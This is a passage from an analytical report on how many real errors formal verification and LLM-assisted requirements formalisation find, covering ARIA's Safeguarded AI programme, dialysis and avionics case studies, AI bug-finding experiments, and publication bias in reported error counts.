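For each camera image, the monitor proposed by Mavridou and colleagues uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. It treats `on_path` or `cone_encounter` as true if the score for the matching caption is above 0.4. The formula is exact, but the truth values of its variables depend on a neural network's scores. If the monitor reports a violation, the rover may have stopped, CLIP may have overlooked the cone, or 0.4 may have been the wrong threshold. Each alarm would therefore need more investigation than a counterexample from a model checker does. The proposal is an early research idea and includes no count of errors,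 and Mavridou and colleagues acknowledge that models like CLIP still struggle with complicated spatial relationships.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest of these efforts by budget is a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027, with a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

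In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's director, Ammann, wrote that the programme had moved £18 million from training its own models to building verification tools because AI had progressed faster than expected. She also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now starts with applications in cybersecurity and plans to move on to control systems for energy, transport or medical devices as the tools mature.

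The first errors the programme finds will therefore probably be in conventional software, even if AI agents have written the software or the proofs. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. This is good evidence that few exploitable errors remained in those components. It doesn't show how many errors the verification had found, or how well the method would work on a learned controller.

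Some of the tooling projects do concern learned components. ARIA lists an Oxford project on certifying AI agents, and one at Birmingham on certificates, which are compact pieces of evidence that a system meets its specification. One well-known kind, a barrier function, assigns a number B to every state of a system so that

- B is zero or less in every starting state,
- B is above zero in every dangerous state, and
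- no step leads from a state where B is zero or less to one where it is above zero.

If all three hold, the system can never reach a dangerous state. Finding a suitable B for a neural controller is hard, but a second neural network can search for one. The search doesn't have to be reliable, because a small trusted program can check each candidate and reject bad ones.

Such certificates are designed to establish safety and are less useful for finding errors. When a candidate fails the check, the controller may be dangerous, or the search may just have produced a poor B. A project that counted rejected candidates would mostly be counting poor choices of B.

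Ammann's plan contains no count of errors so far. It defines success as credible demonstrations on important systems and a toolkit that makes them possible. Those are sensible aims, but the programme could achieve them without showing how many errors verification finds, unless the application teams record what was wrong with each system before it was verified.

### Can anyone specify safety in the real world?

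ARIA's original plan resembles a wider proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe in that model, and a verifier that checks an AI system's outputs against both. Critics doubt that anyone can produce the model and the specification for the cases that matter. If they are right, better provers will not find many more serious errors, because they will have nothing suitable to check.

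Ammann also co-authored the proposal, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives her personal reply to its critics. One of them, Andrew Dickson, objects that proofs apply to simplified models and not to the world. His example is the software of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Formal verification showed that the program would run correctly, but not that the lander would land.

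Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model. Her answer is that the model can be deliberately generous. If it allows everything the real world might do, and some things it never would, then whatever is proved for the model is also true of the world:

`real behaviours ⊆ modelled behaviours`

The symbol means that everything on the left is included on the right. For example, a model might include only the condition that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. This can be true without anyone knowing the exact temperature, and it may be enough for the proof.

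The argument is valid, but following it produces more false alarms. The more a model allows, the more counterexamples will involve events that never happen, like the aeroplane that rolled through 90 degrees in a fortieth of a second. Ammann gives the example of a check on synthetic DNA. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, she would test whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, though she concedes that this would also block some helpful gene therapies. A more permissive model produces more findings, but engineers confirm a smaller share of them.

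The verifier also can't prove that the model allows for a wide enough range of behaviour. People have to judge that from physics, measurements and experience, and they may be wrong. Ammann would therefore add a monitor that compares the world with the model and switches to a simpler backup when they disagree. The proof guarantees safety only if the model is right, so the monitor is useful for detecting signs that it's wrong. A commenter on Ammann's reply overlooks this condition in objecting that monitoring would be "entirely pointless" if there really were a guarantee.

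A better objection is that the monitor may notice too late. In one arrangement Ammann describes, the verifier only has to show that the advanced controller won't, over the next couple of steps, take the system into a state from which the backup can't recover. This property is much easier to specify than safety in general, and it applies whether or not the advanced controller is a neural network. However, most of the errors that checking it would reveal are in the switching logic, the backup or the model of what the backup can do. Earlier projects, such as the trial on the drone's redundancy manager, also found their errors in these parts.

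Dickson also argues that supporters promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the proposal doesn't depend on this, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. Such a limit is a more realistic goal, but it makes the findings harder to interpret. Suppose the limit is 1% and the lowest upper bound a tool can prove is 3%. The true probability might be 2.9%, in which case the system is too dangerous, or 0.5%, in which case the calculation was too cautious. Engineers can examine the sequence of events in a counterexample, but a bound of 3% doesn't come with one.

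Dickson and Ammann partly agree on the scope of the method. Dickson doesn't expect anyone to prove that a chatbot will never misinform people, and Ammann agrees that chatbots are a poor fit because natural language is too open. She expects the approach to suit fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Dickson accepts that formal methods can verify software, and Ammann thinks that securing critical software would be worthwhile even if nothing else worked. They disagree mainly about systems between these extremes, such as drones and DNA synthesisers, and about how soon AI will help people to model them.

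Over the next few years, even supporters have reason to expect most confirmed errors to come from software and control logic, and few from how learned components behave in open environments. The kind of error that matters most may also change. Ammann notes in her plan for ARIA that as machines take over the work of proof, trust depends on the specifications and the assumptions around them. If a specification omits the wheelchair user or measures the distance between the wrong two points, a faster prover will only show sooner that the system meets a faulty specification.

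## Language models that write and check formal requirements

Language models can now write specifications as well as help to prove them. This could make formalisation take much less work, but a model can misread a requirement just as an analyst can. The language models in this section are used to check other systems, all of which are conventional software except for the small neural network among the Lockheed Martin problems.

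### From a sentence to a formula and back

A language model first translates each requirement into a formula. A solver or model checker then runs the same checks as it would on a formula written by hand. Finally, someone has to check that the formula means the same thing as the requirement. An engineer who can read logic can do this directly. Otherwise, a language model can translate the formula back into English, and the engineer can compare the translation with the original requirement.

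The solver can't replace this last step, because a formula can be well formed and still be wrong. Suppose that a dialysis machine must sound an alarm "for fluid temperatures below 33 °C and above 40 °C". The engineers mean

`G((temp < 33 | temp > 40) => alarm)`

but a model might instead produce

`G((temp <= 33 | temp >= 40) => alarm)` or `G((temp < 33 & temp > 40) => alarm)`

The first of these alternatives also requires an alarm at exactly 33 and 40 degrees. The other copies the "and" from the English sentence. No temperature is both below 33 and above 40, so it never requires an alarm at all. The table shows what happens when a checker applies each formula to a correct machine and to one that has no alarm for high temperatures:

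| The formula requires an alarm when the temperature is | Correct machine | Machine with no high-temperature alarm |
|---|---|---|
| below 33 or above 40 (as intended) | Passes | Fails |
| 33 or below, or 40 or above | Fails (false finding) | Fails |
| both below 33 and above 40 | Passes | Passes (serious error missed) |

A translation error can therefore make the count of errors too high or too low. As with VTT's models, a false finding usually leads to a correction, but nobody investigates a pass. A vacuity check would reveal the mistake in this case because the formula's condition can never arise, but it would miss most wrong formulas because their conditions can arise.

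Translating the formula back into English helps only if someone compares the result with the original sentence. If a model translates the faulty formula into English and then translates that English back into logic, it will probably produce the same faulty formula, so an automatic comparison would find no difference.

### Sixty-four requirements for a dialysis machine

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) describes VERIMED, a tool that combines a language model with a solver. Hall and Eiers tested it on 64 safety requirements from a published case study of a haemodialysis machine, which cleans a patient's blood.

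VERIMED first looks for ambiguity. The model translates each requirement five times, with a setting that encourages it to vary its answers, and the solver compares the results. Two formulas f and g have the same meaning if neither of these can ever be true:

`f & !g` and `g & !f`

Twelve of the 64 requirements produced more than one meaning. One of them gave a temperature range of 33 to 40 °C, and some translations included the limits themselves while others did not. The solver returned 33 and 40 as the values where the translations differed, and the model rewrote the English to remove the ambiguity. After the rewriting, the translations of each of the twelve requirements had the same meaning.

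Agreement doesn't show that the model chose the right meaning, so VERIMED has a person review the rewritten text. Five translations by one model may also share a misreading, which is harder to notice because the requirement then looks unambiguous. Easterbrook and Callahan's four readers all disagreed about the Space Station's bus, but people probably differ more than repeated runs of one model do.

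The solver then checked the whole set and found it consistent, but two requirements were redundant because the others already guaranteed them. One covers the case where the pressure in the line that returns blood to the patient's vein falls below its lower limit. Another requirement is that this pressure must stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit, so if the machine always meets it, the low-pressure case never arises. The second redundant requirement covers the case where the fluid's electrical conductivity leaves its permitted range, which another requirement also forbids.

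Deleting either one could be dangerous. A line can come loose and the pressure can drop whatever the requirements are, and a rule for low pressure is needed when another rule has failed. Hall and Eiers sensibly treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer to look again, so these two findings are not confirmed errors. Whether they count as vacuous depends on the definition. Hall and Eiers report no vacuous requirements because they test each condition only against background facts, such as that flow rates can't be negative. Under Post and Hoenicke's definition, which is based on the whole set of requirements, both of the redundant ones would be vacuous.

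Hall and Eiers also altered the requirements in 256 ways, based on the kinds of fault in US incident reports on dialysis machines, and VERIMED detected 249 of the changes (97%). The solver did this by comparing each altered version with the formula for the original. The test shows that the translation preserves small differences in meaning, but not that VERIMED would find 97% of the faults in a new document, because a real project has no correct copy to compare with.

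The back-translation test has a similar limit. It checks whether the formulas match the English derived from them, so a consistent misreading of the original requirements would also pass. All 64 formulas kept their meaning when the model translated them into English and back into logic. In a second specification, which has 144 requirements for a pain-relief pump, 135 kept their meaning on the first attempt and the other nine did after one repair.

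Solver output seems to help a model correct itself. Hall and Eiers asked 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do in a given situation. Without feedback, 55.4% of the model's answers followed from the formal requirements. This rose to 80.0% when the model was told which requirements it had violated, and to 98.5% when it also received a counterexample. The solver marked the answers against the formal requirements, so these percentages measure accuracy only if those requirements are right.

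### The Lockheed Martin problems again

In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) reused the Lockheed Martin problems that the NASA team had formalised, because a translation is easier to judge against one that experts wrote by hand. Their workflow, SpecVerify, used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn requirements into checks inside the program code, and a model checker called ESBMC to search for violations. It covered nine of the ten problems, with 58 requirements.

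The model's version was logically equivalent to the hand-written one for 46 of the 58 requirements, or 79.31%. The NASA team had been unable to write a property for four of the other requirements, so the model's version was equivalent for 46 of the 54 that had a hand-written version, or 85%.

One difference that Wang and colleagues discuss as a misunderstanding came from the requirements document rather than from a mistake by the model. The document defined a "miscompare" as any difference between the input signals, while the code looked for one signal that disagreed with the other two. The model followed the document's definition, which was wrong or at least too simple. A project that scored the translation only against the experts' version would record a translation error and might overlook the error in the requirement.

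In another case, the NASA team had assumed that the aircraft weighs more than zero, but this wasn't in the document and the model left it out. A checker could then return a counterexample in which the aircraft has zero weight, and an engineer would have to reject it.

People make translation errors too. Wang and colleagues found that in one property for the control-loop regulators, the NASA team had connected part of the logic to a constant zero instead of an operation that adds one. The check therefore ignored inputs above 50 and could have missed violations. The error was discovered because there were two versions of the same property, which supports having a second translation, whether a person or a language model writes it.

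SpecVerify reached a verdict on 27 of the 58 requirements, the same number as NASA's tools, and found two errors that the earlier tools had missed. In the one that Wang and colleagues explain, a function has to pick the middle one of three readings, and does so by choosing the reading closest to their average. This always works with exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the counterexample, the readings are about 1.8 × 10²⁴, 2.0 and 0.0000000002. The first is so large that rounding removes the difference between the other two readings' calculated distances from the average, and the function returns the smallest reading instead of 2.0.

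Running the program confirmed the fault. NASA's tool had missed the fault because it calculated with exact fractions, whereas ESBMC rounds as the real computer does. Finding the error therefore depended on the model checker, and a hand-written property would have exposed it equally well. The error's severity is unclear. No working sensor would report a value as large as 10²⁴, but choosing the middle of three readings is meant to protect against a faulty sensor.

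The 79% may also overstate how well the model translates requirements. The model received the program code along with each requirement, so it could have written some properties to match what the code did. It may have seen NASA's analysis, published in 2020, during training. The programs were also short, between 41 and 251 lines. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and newer ones may well translate better. The choice of model already made a large difference, as 23 of the 58 properties were unusable when one of OpenAI's models was used instead.

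*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a much lower figure. On one benchmark, 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning tasks, had the right meaning. A translation has to get the objects, the starting situation and the goal all right, and that alone could explain much of the gap. If a translation has five independent parts and each is right 79% of the time, the whole is right about 31% of the time (0.79⁵). The same arithmetic applies to a set of requirements, where one wrong formula can create or hide a conflict with any of the others.

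The survey covers plans made by AI agents, not industrial requirements, and Dantas and colleagues give most of their main claims the lowest certainty grade. Neither 79% nor 25% is a reliable estimate of the accuracy to expect on a new project.

### Seventy-five issues in a car maker's documents

*LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (Zhou, Towey and Chen, 2026) reports a case study in which the carmaker NIO used a language model to check program code against its own requirements for the security of the WiFi in its cars. One AI agent extracts rules from the English text and sets aside anything contradictory, ambiguous or impossible to check. A second agent reads the code and judges whether it follows the rules. The method uses no formal logic or solver, so its results are a model's judgments and not proofs.

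The first agent reported 75 issues in 222 items, or about one for every three items. One item required passwords to contain upper- and lowercase letters, digits and special characters, but gave an example that broke this rule. The mistake had gone unnoticed for more than a year. Another required the WiFi hotspot to switch off when the system was "not in use" but didn't define the phrase, and the code checked only whether the hotspot itself was inactive.

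Zhou and colleagues don't report whether anyone confirmed the 75 issues, and they don't grade them by severity. People inspected the rules extracted from the WiFi security requirements and found no incorrect ones, but this checked only statements the agent accepted, and the 75 issues concern statements it flagged. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how many rules or issues the agent missed. Its output varied between runs even at the most repeatable setting, so they merged the results of up to three runs.

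The study's one firm result concerns the code. The second agent reported eight failures or uncertain cases in code that had already passed its tests. One was a high-priority fault, which NIO's developers fixed. If findings are judged by whether a project's own engineers agreed to correct them, this fault counts for more than all 75 issues in the requirements. But its priority rating was for cybersecurity, and nothing in the study indicates that it could have caused an accident.

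### Twenty-one bugs, with and without the rule

A written requirement may help a language model even if nobody translates it into formal logic. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) described an experiment on logic bugs, which are cases where software breaks a rule about how it should behave without necessarily crashing. These rules are often unwritten. The researchers compared how many bugs a model found when they gave it the rule with how many it found when it had to work out the rule from the code.

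Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes how the researchers tested the model Claude Mythos 5 on 21 bugs that became known between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database SQLite, and the rest were in software for compressing data or handling images. The model received the code from before each repair and had three attempts at each bug. It succeeded if it produced an input on which the faulty and repaired versions gave different results.

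| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by the model | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution, which explores paths through the code mathematically | 0 | 2 confirmed by the tool, out of 13 the model noticed while reading |
| Fuzzing, which tries large numbers of generated inputs | 0 | 1 |

With the rule supplied, code review found nine more bugs and informal proofs found thirteen more. An informal proof is an argument in words that the code is correct, and no software checks its steps. This method plausibly gained the most because an argument for correctness needs a statement of what "correct" means.

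The experiment probably exaggerates how much a requirement would help in practice. The researchers knew which requirement each bug violated and gave the model that one, which also narrowed down where to look. If a project had 500 requirements and its code violated three, the developers wouldn't know which three. The model would have to check the code against all 500, and might raise false alarms on many of the 497 that the code satisfies. A better test would include both requirements that the code violates and requirements that it satisfies.

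Stronger models also need the rule less. In code review without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found fifteen. The models may have remembered some of these bugs rather than found them in the code. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing any code, Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten that dated from 2024 or earlier. Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recalled and ten of the other twelve.

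None of this code was safety-critical, so the result may not fully carry over to code that is. A model can infer that unpacking a compressed file should give back the original, but it is much less likely to infer from a reactor's control logic that a certain valve must close when the pressure returns to normal, because the reason lies in how the plant works. Written requirements may therefore matter more for safety-critical code than they did here, though nobody has run the same experiment on such code.

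### Proofs for 123 libraries

The best evidence that formal work is starting to require less expert time also comes from Anthropic. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a joint project with the verification company Theorem. Such proofs used to take experts years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for testing open-source software (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

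Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program generated inputs to see if it crashes. It turned each test into a mathematical statement covering every permitted input, then wrote a proof. *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, from the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof for 239 entry points, the places where other programs call a library. That is too much for anyone to read, but a separate program called Rocq checked every step and would have rejected a faulty proof.

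РБК-Україна reports that the work revealed hundreds of errors, including some that testing had missed for years. One could make a program write outside its permitted memory while unpacking data. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of nearly 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. The errors are confirmed in the sense that the proof failed until Claude repaired the code. However, most are security flaws, and РБК-Україна doesn't rate their severity.

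The proofs show only that a library won't crash or misuse memory in the specified ways, under the assumptions written into each proof. They don't show that its output is correct, so an image decoder that returned every picture upside down could pass. They apply to single-threaded programs for one type of processor, in a mathematical model of Linux. Because the statements came from existing tests, Claude didn't have to interpret an engineer's description of what the software was for.

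So it now takes far less work to prove properties that almost every program should have, but the reduction may be much smaller for working out what a particular braking system or infusion pump should do.

### More serious errors, or more to review?

Formalising requirements is only part of the work. If translating the requirements into formal language had taken no time, Post and Hoenicke would have saved at most 25 hours at Bosch, and they would still have had to repair the conflicts.

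Using a model to formalise more requirements can lead engineers to find fewer serious errors if they don't have time to review all the findings. In an invented example, a project has 1,000 requirements, and its engineers have 100 hours to review findings, at an hour each. Analysts formalise the 200 riskiest requirements by hand and get 40 findings, 4 of them serious. The engineers review all 40 and find all 4 serious errors. If a model instead formalises all 1,000 requirements and produces 300 findings, 10 of them serious, the engineers can review only a third. If they choose at random, they can expect to find about 3 serious errors, fewer than before. If they could tell in advance which findings were serious, they would find all 10.

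An hour is a realistic estimate for reviewing each finding. Before reporting bugs that an AI agent had found in open-source software, Anthropic had three experts review each one, which took an average of one hour per bug. Its own researchers then rechecked the bugs that passed this review. They did this only for the highest-priority bugs.

Choosing which findings to act on is difficult, however. Outside reviewers did not uphold most of Claude Mythos Preview's "critical" ratings, and nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the 23,019 possible security flaws it found, according to Help Net Security. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had disclosed to them, and that some had asked the company to slow down. The model found these flaws by reading code rather than by checking formal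 requirements, but engineers have limited time to deal with findings from either method.

Amazon says its Project C2, which uses mathematical proof and logic, has found around 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects, according to iTnews' *AWS unveils new software bug finder*. Amazon did not report in the announcement how many were serious. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, Keles (2026), a testing researcher who had filed more than 500 bug reports in a month, wondered whether bugs that billions of users had never encountered were "just not that important in the first place".

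Findings should be more useful in safety-critical projects than in open-source ones, because safety-critical projects have paid staff whose job includes resolving them, and a rare case can matter a great deal in a reactor. If such a project formalises nothing because it can't afford to, even a rough automatic translation of its requirements would probably reveal some serious errors it now misses. The gain is less certain for a project that already formalises its riskiest requirements, since reviewing the rest may uncover fewer serious errors per hour.

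Using language models to translate requirements could also remove the step that used to find the most errors. In the NASA studies, most errors surfaced while a person was writing the formulas and had to ask what the text meant. Comparing several translations, as VERIMED does, raises some of those questions, and so does setting unclear statements aside, as NIO's agent does. But a model that has to produce a formula will usually produce one even when the text is unclear. When a jet-engine requirement said to "appropriately switch" between modes, the analysts asked the engineers about it, but a model would probably replace "appropriately" with some plausible condition.

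## How selection and reporting distort the counts

The counts in the earlier sections cover only the projects people chose to check and the results they chose to publish. Some of those choices make formal verification look more productive than it is, while others hide errors that it found. Only one system in this section, a neural network, has a learned component, although another project concerns the software that runs language models.

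### Choices made before the first check

Relying on companies that volunteer for pilots could raise or lower the error counts. A company may agree to a pilot because its requirements have caused trouble, and analysts will then find more errors there than at a typical company. But a company with well-kept documents and curious engineers is also likely to volunteer, and analysts will find fewer errors there.

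Looking only at finished work has a clearer effect, since it excludes projects that gave up on their proofs halfway. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reviews deployed systems to assess whether formal verification is practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects. A team can learn from the review how successful projects worked, but not how often attempts succeed.

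The Space Shuttle requirements were selected in two stages. NASA's pilot project first picked several change requests as "promising targets to demonstrate the utility of formal methods", in Di Vito's words. Di Vito then chose the two most promising functions in the navigation request and found 11 major issues in 110 pages. At that rate, the full 1,000 pages would have contained about 100. If the other pages had only a third as many issues per page, the total would be about 41.

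A manager with a small budget would also start with the most promising part, so the Shuttle rate is a reasonable guide for that manager. Multiplying that rate by the size of a whole system is misleading.

The analysts' choice of properties affects the count as much as their choice of modules. Pakonen lists the kind of property that exposed each of VTT's 66 reactor issues. Thirteen came from the plain form `G(p => q)`, and eight from `G !p`, which forbids `p`. Another seven came from `G(p => O q)` and a longer variant, the forms he recommends for catching unwanted starts. Requirements documents seldom forbid unwanted starts, so a team that formalised only the written requirements would probably have missed some of those seven. Luck can also affect the count, as in the example of the operator's reset button, where the analyst found the fault while checking a requirement about something else.

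With a neural network, the result can depend even more on which situations the analysts check. Slides from Collins Aerospace (Cofer, 2023) describe using a tool called Marabou to check a Boeing network that steers an aircraft away from others. When both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away, as its designers expected. When the other aircraft was approaching and already at the minimum distance, the network did not turn away. Analysts who had checked only the first situation would have reported no errors. The same slide lists "Coverage of input space?" as an open question.

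Some modelling choices lower the count. Pakonen says VTT modelled the reactors' control logic "in a vacuum", without failures in the hardware that runs it. Designers mean the logic to tolerate such failures, but the 66 issues can't include faults that appear only when the hardware fails. VTT later added single hardware failures to its old models with almost no increase in computing time, so future counts could include these faults.

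Checking a mature design also lowers the count. Suppose a design starts with 40 errors, reviews and tests remove 36 of them, and a model checker finds half of the errors present when it runs. A team will report 20 errors if it runs the checker first, but two if it runs it last. This is one reason Rockwell Collins's 98 errors and VTT's 66 aren't comparable.

### Who checks, who pays and who judges

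| Work | Who did the formal checking | Who paid or supplied the project | Who judged the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle navigation | A contractor working for NASA | NASA | The Shuttle project's own analysts |
| Finnish reactors | VTT, which helped to develop the modelling tool | The regulator and the utilities | VTT rated the possible effects |
| Drone redundancy manager | Rockwell Collins, which had built the tools | The US Air Force | Lockheed Martin, which made the drone |
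| SHOLIS, the naval helicopter system | Praxis, which owned the SPARK tools | A commercial project for British naval ships | The project team |
| Car requirements | Post, who worked at Bosch, and Hoenicke | Bosch supplied the requirements | Post and Hoenicke |

In all five cases, the people who did the checking had some reason to want it to succeed. That may have affected which errors they pursued and how they described them, though it doesn't mean the errors weren't real. Di Vito mentions that submitting issues officially allowed his team to get "credit" for them. A team that earns credit for each issue has a reason to submit small ones separately, and 75 of his team's 86 issues were minor.

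Lockheed Martin, which graded the drone errors, had no reason to exaggerate Rockwell Collins's success, but it was grading faults in its own product, which could have biased the grades in a different way. The grades may well be right, but they would be more convincing if they came from a rater with no connection to either company.

VTT's clients had less reason to favour the method, apart from Fortum, which had helped to develop the modelling tool. A research sponsor often already believes that a method works and pays for a demonstration. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) introduces Keystone, a project to build software for running language models, with machine-checked proofs that it behaves correctly. Such software must separate the queries of customers who share a processor, so an error could expose one customer's data to another. Keystone's funding comes from a call by ARIA's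 Safeguarded AI programme, whose premise is that AI can make formal methods fast enough to use widely. The paper acknowledges that this premise "aligns closely" with its own argument.

Researchers naturally apply for money from funders who share their views, so this is not improper, but it means that sceptics will run few of the pilots. The same applies to an attempt to verify part of the Linux kernel's implementation of WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted connections. According to Galois' *High Voltage*, a centre at the research organisation RAND conceived and funded the project, and two companies, Galois and Math, Inc., will carry it out. Its stated purpose is "to demonstrate" that AI-assisted verification can handle critical infrastructure at commercial speed.

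### The pilots that nobody hears about

Confidentiality keeps some results from being published. Pakonen notes, for example, that VTT needed its clients' permission to use their models and counterexamples in research. A company has most reason to refuse permission when an error is embarrassing, and a dangerous error in a finished product is especially embarrassing. Confidentiality therefore probably lowers the published number of serious errors more than the number of minor ones.

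Pilots that find little also tend to go unpublished, and an invented example gives an idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose that 100 companies each run one pilot, and that a pilot finds three serious errors on average. The number varies by chance according to the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent, rare events. The probability of finding exactly k errors is then

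`P(k) = 3^k × e^(−3) ÷ k!`

About 5 of the 100 pilots find nothing, 22 find exactly three, and 18 find five or more. If only those 18 publish, the average in the literature is

`3 × P(4 or more) ÷ P(5 or more) = 3 × 0.353 ÷ 0.185 = 5.7`

The shortcut works because, in this distribution, k × P(k) equals 3 × P(k − 1). Averaging the published counts gives almost twice the true figure, even though each count is accurate.

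The published average is also a poor guide to whether the method is any good. The table applies the same rule, publication only with five or more errors, to three different true averages:

| True average per pilot | Share of pilots published | Published average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 18% | 5.7 |
| 5 | 56% | 6.6 |

The true average rises fivefold, but the published average rises by only about a quarter. The share of pilots that get published changes far more, so a list of all the pilots companies started would be more informative than a closer reading of the papers.

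Real projects also differ in quality, which inflates the published average further. If half the companies average one serious error and the other half average five, the overall average is still three, but the published average rises from 5.7 to 6.6. Nearly all the published pilots would then come from the companies that average five.

A threshold of five is strict. If companies leave out only the pilots that find no serious errors, a true average of three per pilot rises only to 3.2 in the published results. But serious errors may be much rarer than that. If the true average is 0.5 per pilot, the same omission raises the published average to 1.3.

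The filter can't have worked exactly like this, because most of the studies don't grade errors by severity. Large totals and interesting examples probably counted for more than the number of serious errors. The filter also isn't absolute, since the drone trial was published even though it found no errors that affected flight safety.

Research on software engineering in general suggests that selective reporting is a real problem. *Incorrect results in software engineering experiments* (Jørgensen, Dybå and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 150 randomly selected experiments and found that the share of statistically significant results was about twice what would be expected without bias by researchers and publishers. That figure doesn't apply to formal verification, where most of the evidence comes from case studies without significance tests, but researchers writing case studies have even more freedom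 to decide what counts as a success.

Fenton, Pfleeger and Glass argued more broadly in *Science and Substance* (1994) that software engineers adopt methods because of anecdotes, expert opinion and flawed research. They wanted claims about methods, including formal methods, to rest on careful experiments instead of advocacy. Some people in the field shared their view of the evidence, and in 1996 Di Vito presented his Shuttle results as "another piece of anecdotal evidence" that writing requirements formally reveals errors. The later studies cover more projects and record more about each, but only the drone trial had a separate testing team, and that trial covered only one system.

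### Errors that verification missed

A count of errors found is only half of the record. To know what share of the errors a method catches, one also needs the number it missed:

`share caught = found ÷ (found + missed)`

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for the missed ones. They examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of the same data on several servers. Their developers had proved that the core of each system was correct. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs:

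| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The "shim layer", which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A server discards its old backup before it has safely written the new one, so a crash in between loses data |
| The specification | 2 | A check in a test program can never fail |
| The verification tools | 3 | After an interruption at the wrong moment, the tool can accept an incorrect program |

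All 16 bugs came from false assumptions. The two in the specification didn't make the existing servers misbehave, but would have let a faulty future version pass verification. Most of the others had more immediate effects, and nine of the 11 in the shim layer could make a server crash or hang. Fonseca and colleagues don't grade the bugs by possible harm, so their study can't be used to count serious errors in the sense used here.

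One of the 11 doesn't fit well in that row. When one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a function generated from Verdi's verified code ran out of memory and crashed a second server that was helping the first catch up. The function's logic was correct, but the proof covered only what it calculated, not how much memory it needed.

The other specification bug, in IronFleet, was a missing requirement. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so a server has to recognise duplicates. Otherwise, a single request to add one to a counter could add two. IronFleet handled duplicates correctly, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the duplicate check by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification.

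IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification left this out, but said they had known about the omission and had not set out to prove that part. They added a comment to the code. The total is therefore 16 or 15, depending on who decides what the requirement should have been.

The test with the seven lines can also be used more generally. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that removes statements, blocks updates or changes conditions in a program, and then runs the verifier again. If the altered program still passes, the specification may be incomplete. This can reveal a missing requirement that a consistency check would not, but only if the programmers implemented the feature that the requirement would cover.

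The study is also good evidence in favour of verification. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, the rules that keep the servers in agreement. They found none, whereas mature systems without proofs had many. They also found no shim-layer bugs in IronFleet, which had the least unverified code. They advise caution about generalising from three systems and 16 bugs, and their count also leaves out the bugs they didn't find.

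People who describe a study can also quote it selectively. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a thread on a system safety mailing list, Faria (2017) objected that an earlier message had quoted the paper misleadingly, and added the passage about the protocols. Jones (2017) admitted quoting selectively, and argued that the fair comparison is between formally verified systems and systems checked by other techniques with the same resources.

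Companies that sell testing have the opposite interest from those that sell proofs. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* discusses bugs in programs that follow Raft, a formally specified protocol that Verdi also uses. Antithesis argues that a specification is rarely complete and that programmers bring their own assumptions to the code. This is a problem with relying on a verified design, unlike the gaps in Verdi, where the proofs also covered the code. Antithesis still calls formal verification "a great starting point" and claims that there would be "many orders of magnitude" more bugs without a specification. That claim can only be a guess, because checking it would take a second set of programs written without the specification. But it is a notable concession from a company with a reason to play down formal methods.

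Counts of the errors that verification found and the errors it missed rarely come from the same project. Fonseca and colleagues counted the errors that the proofs had missed, but not those the developers corrected while writing the proofs. The requirements studies mostly counted the errors that analysts found and did not track errors discovered later. SHOLIS comes closest to a full record, because its team logged the faults it found at every later stage.

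### What experts believe

Surveys can collect experience that never reaches a journal, but they collect it as opinion. In a 2020 survey by Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 130 experts in formal methods answered 30 questions about the field's past, present and future. People who have built a career on a method know its difficulties well, but they are also the most likely to believe in it. Such a group includes few engineers who tried the method once and gave up.

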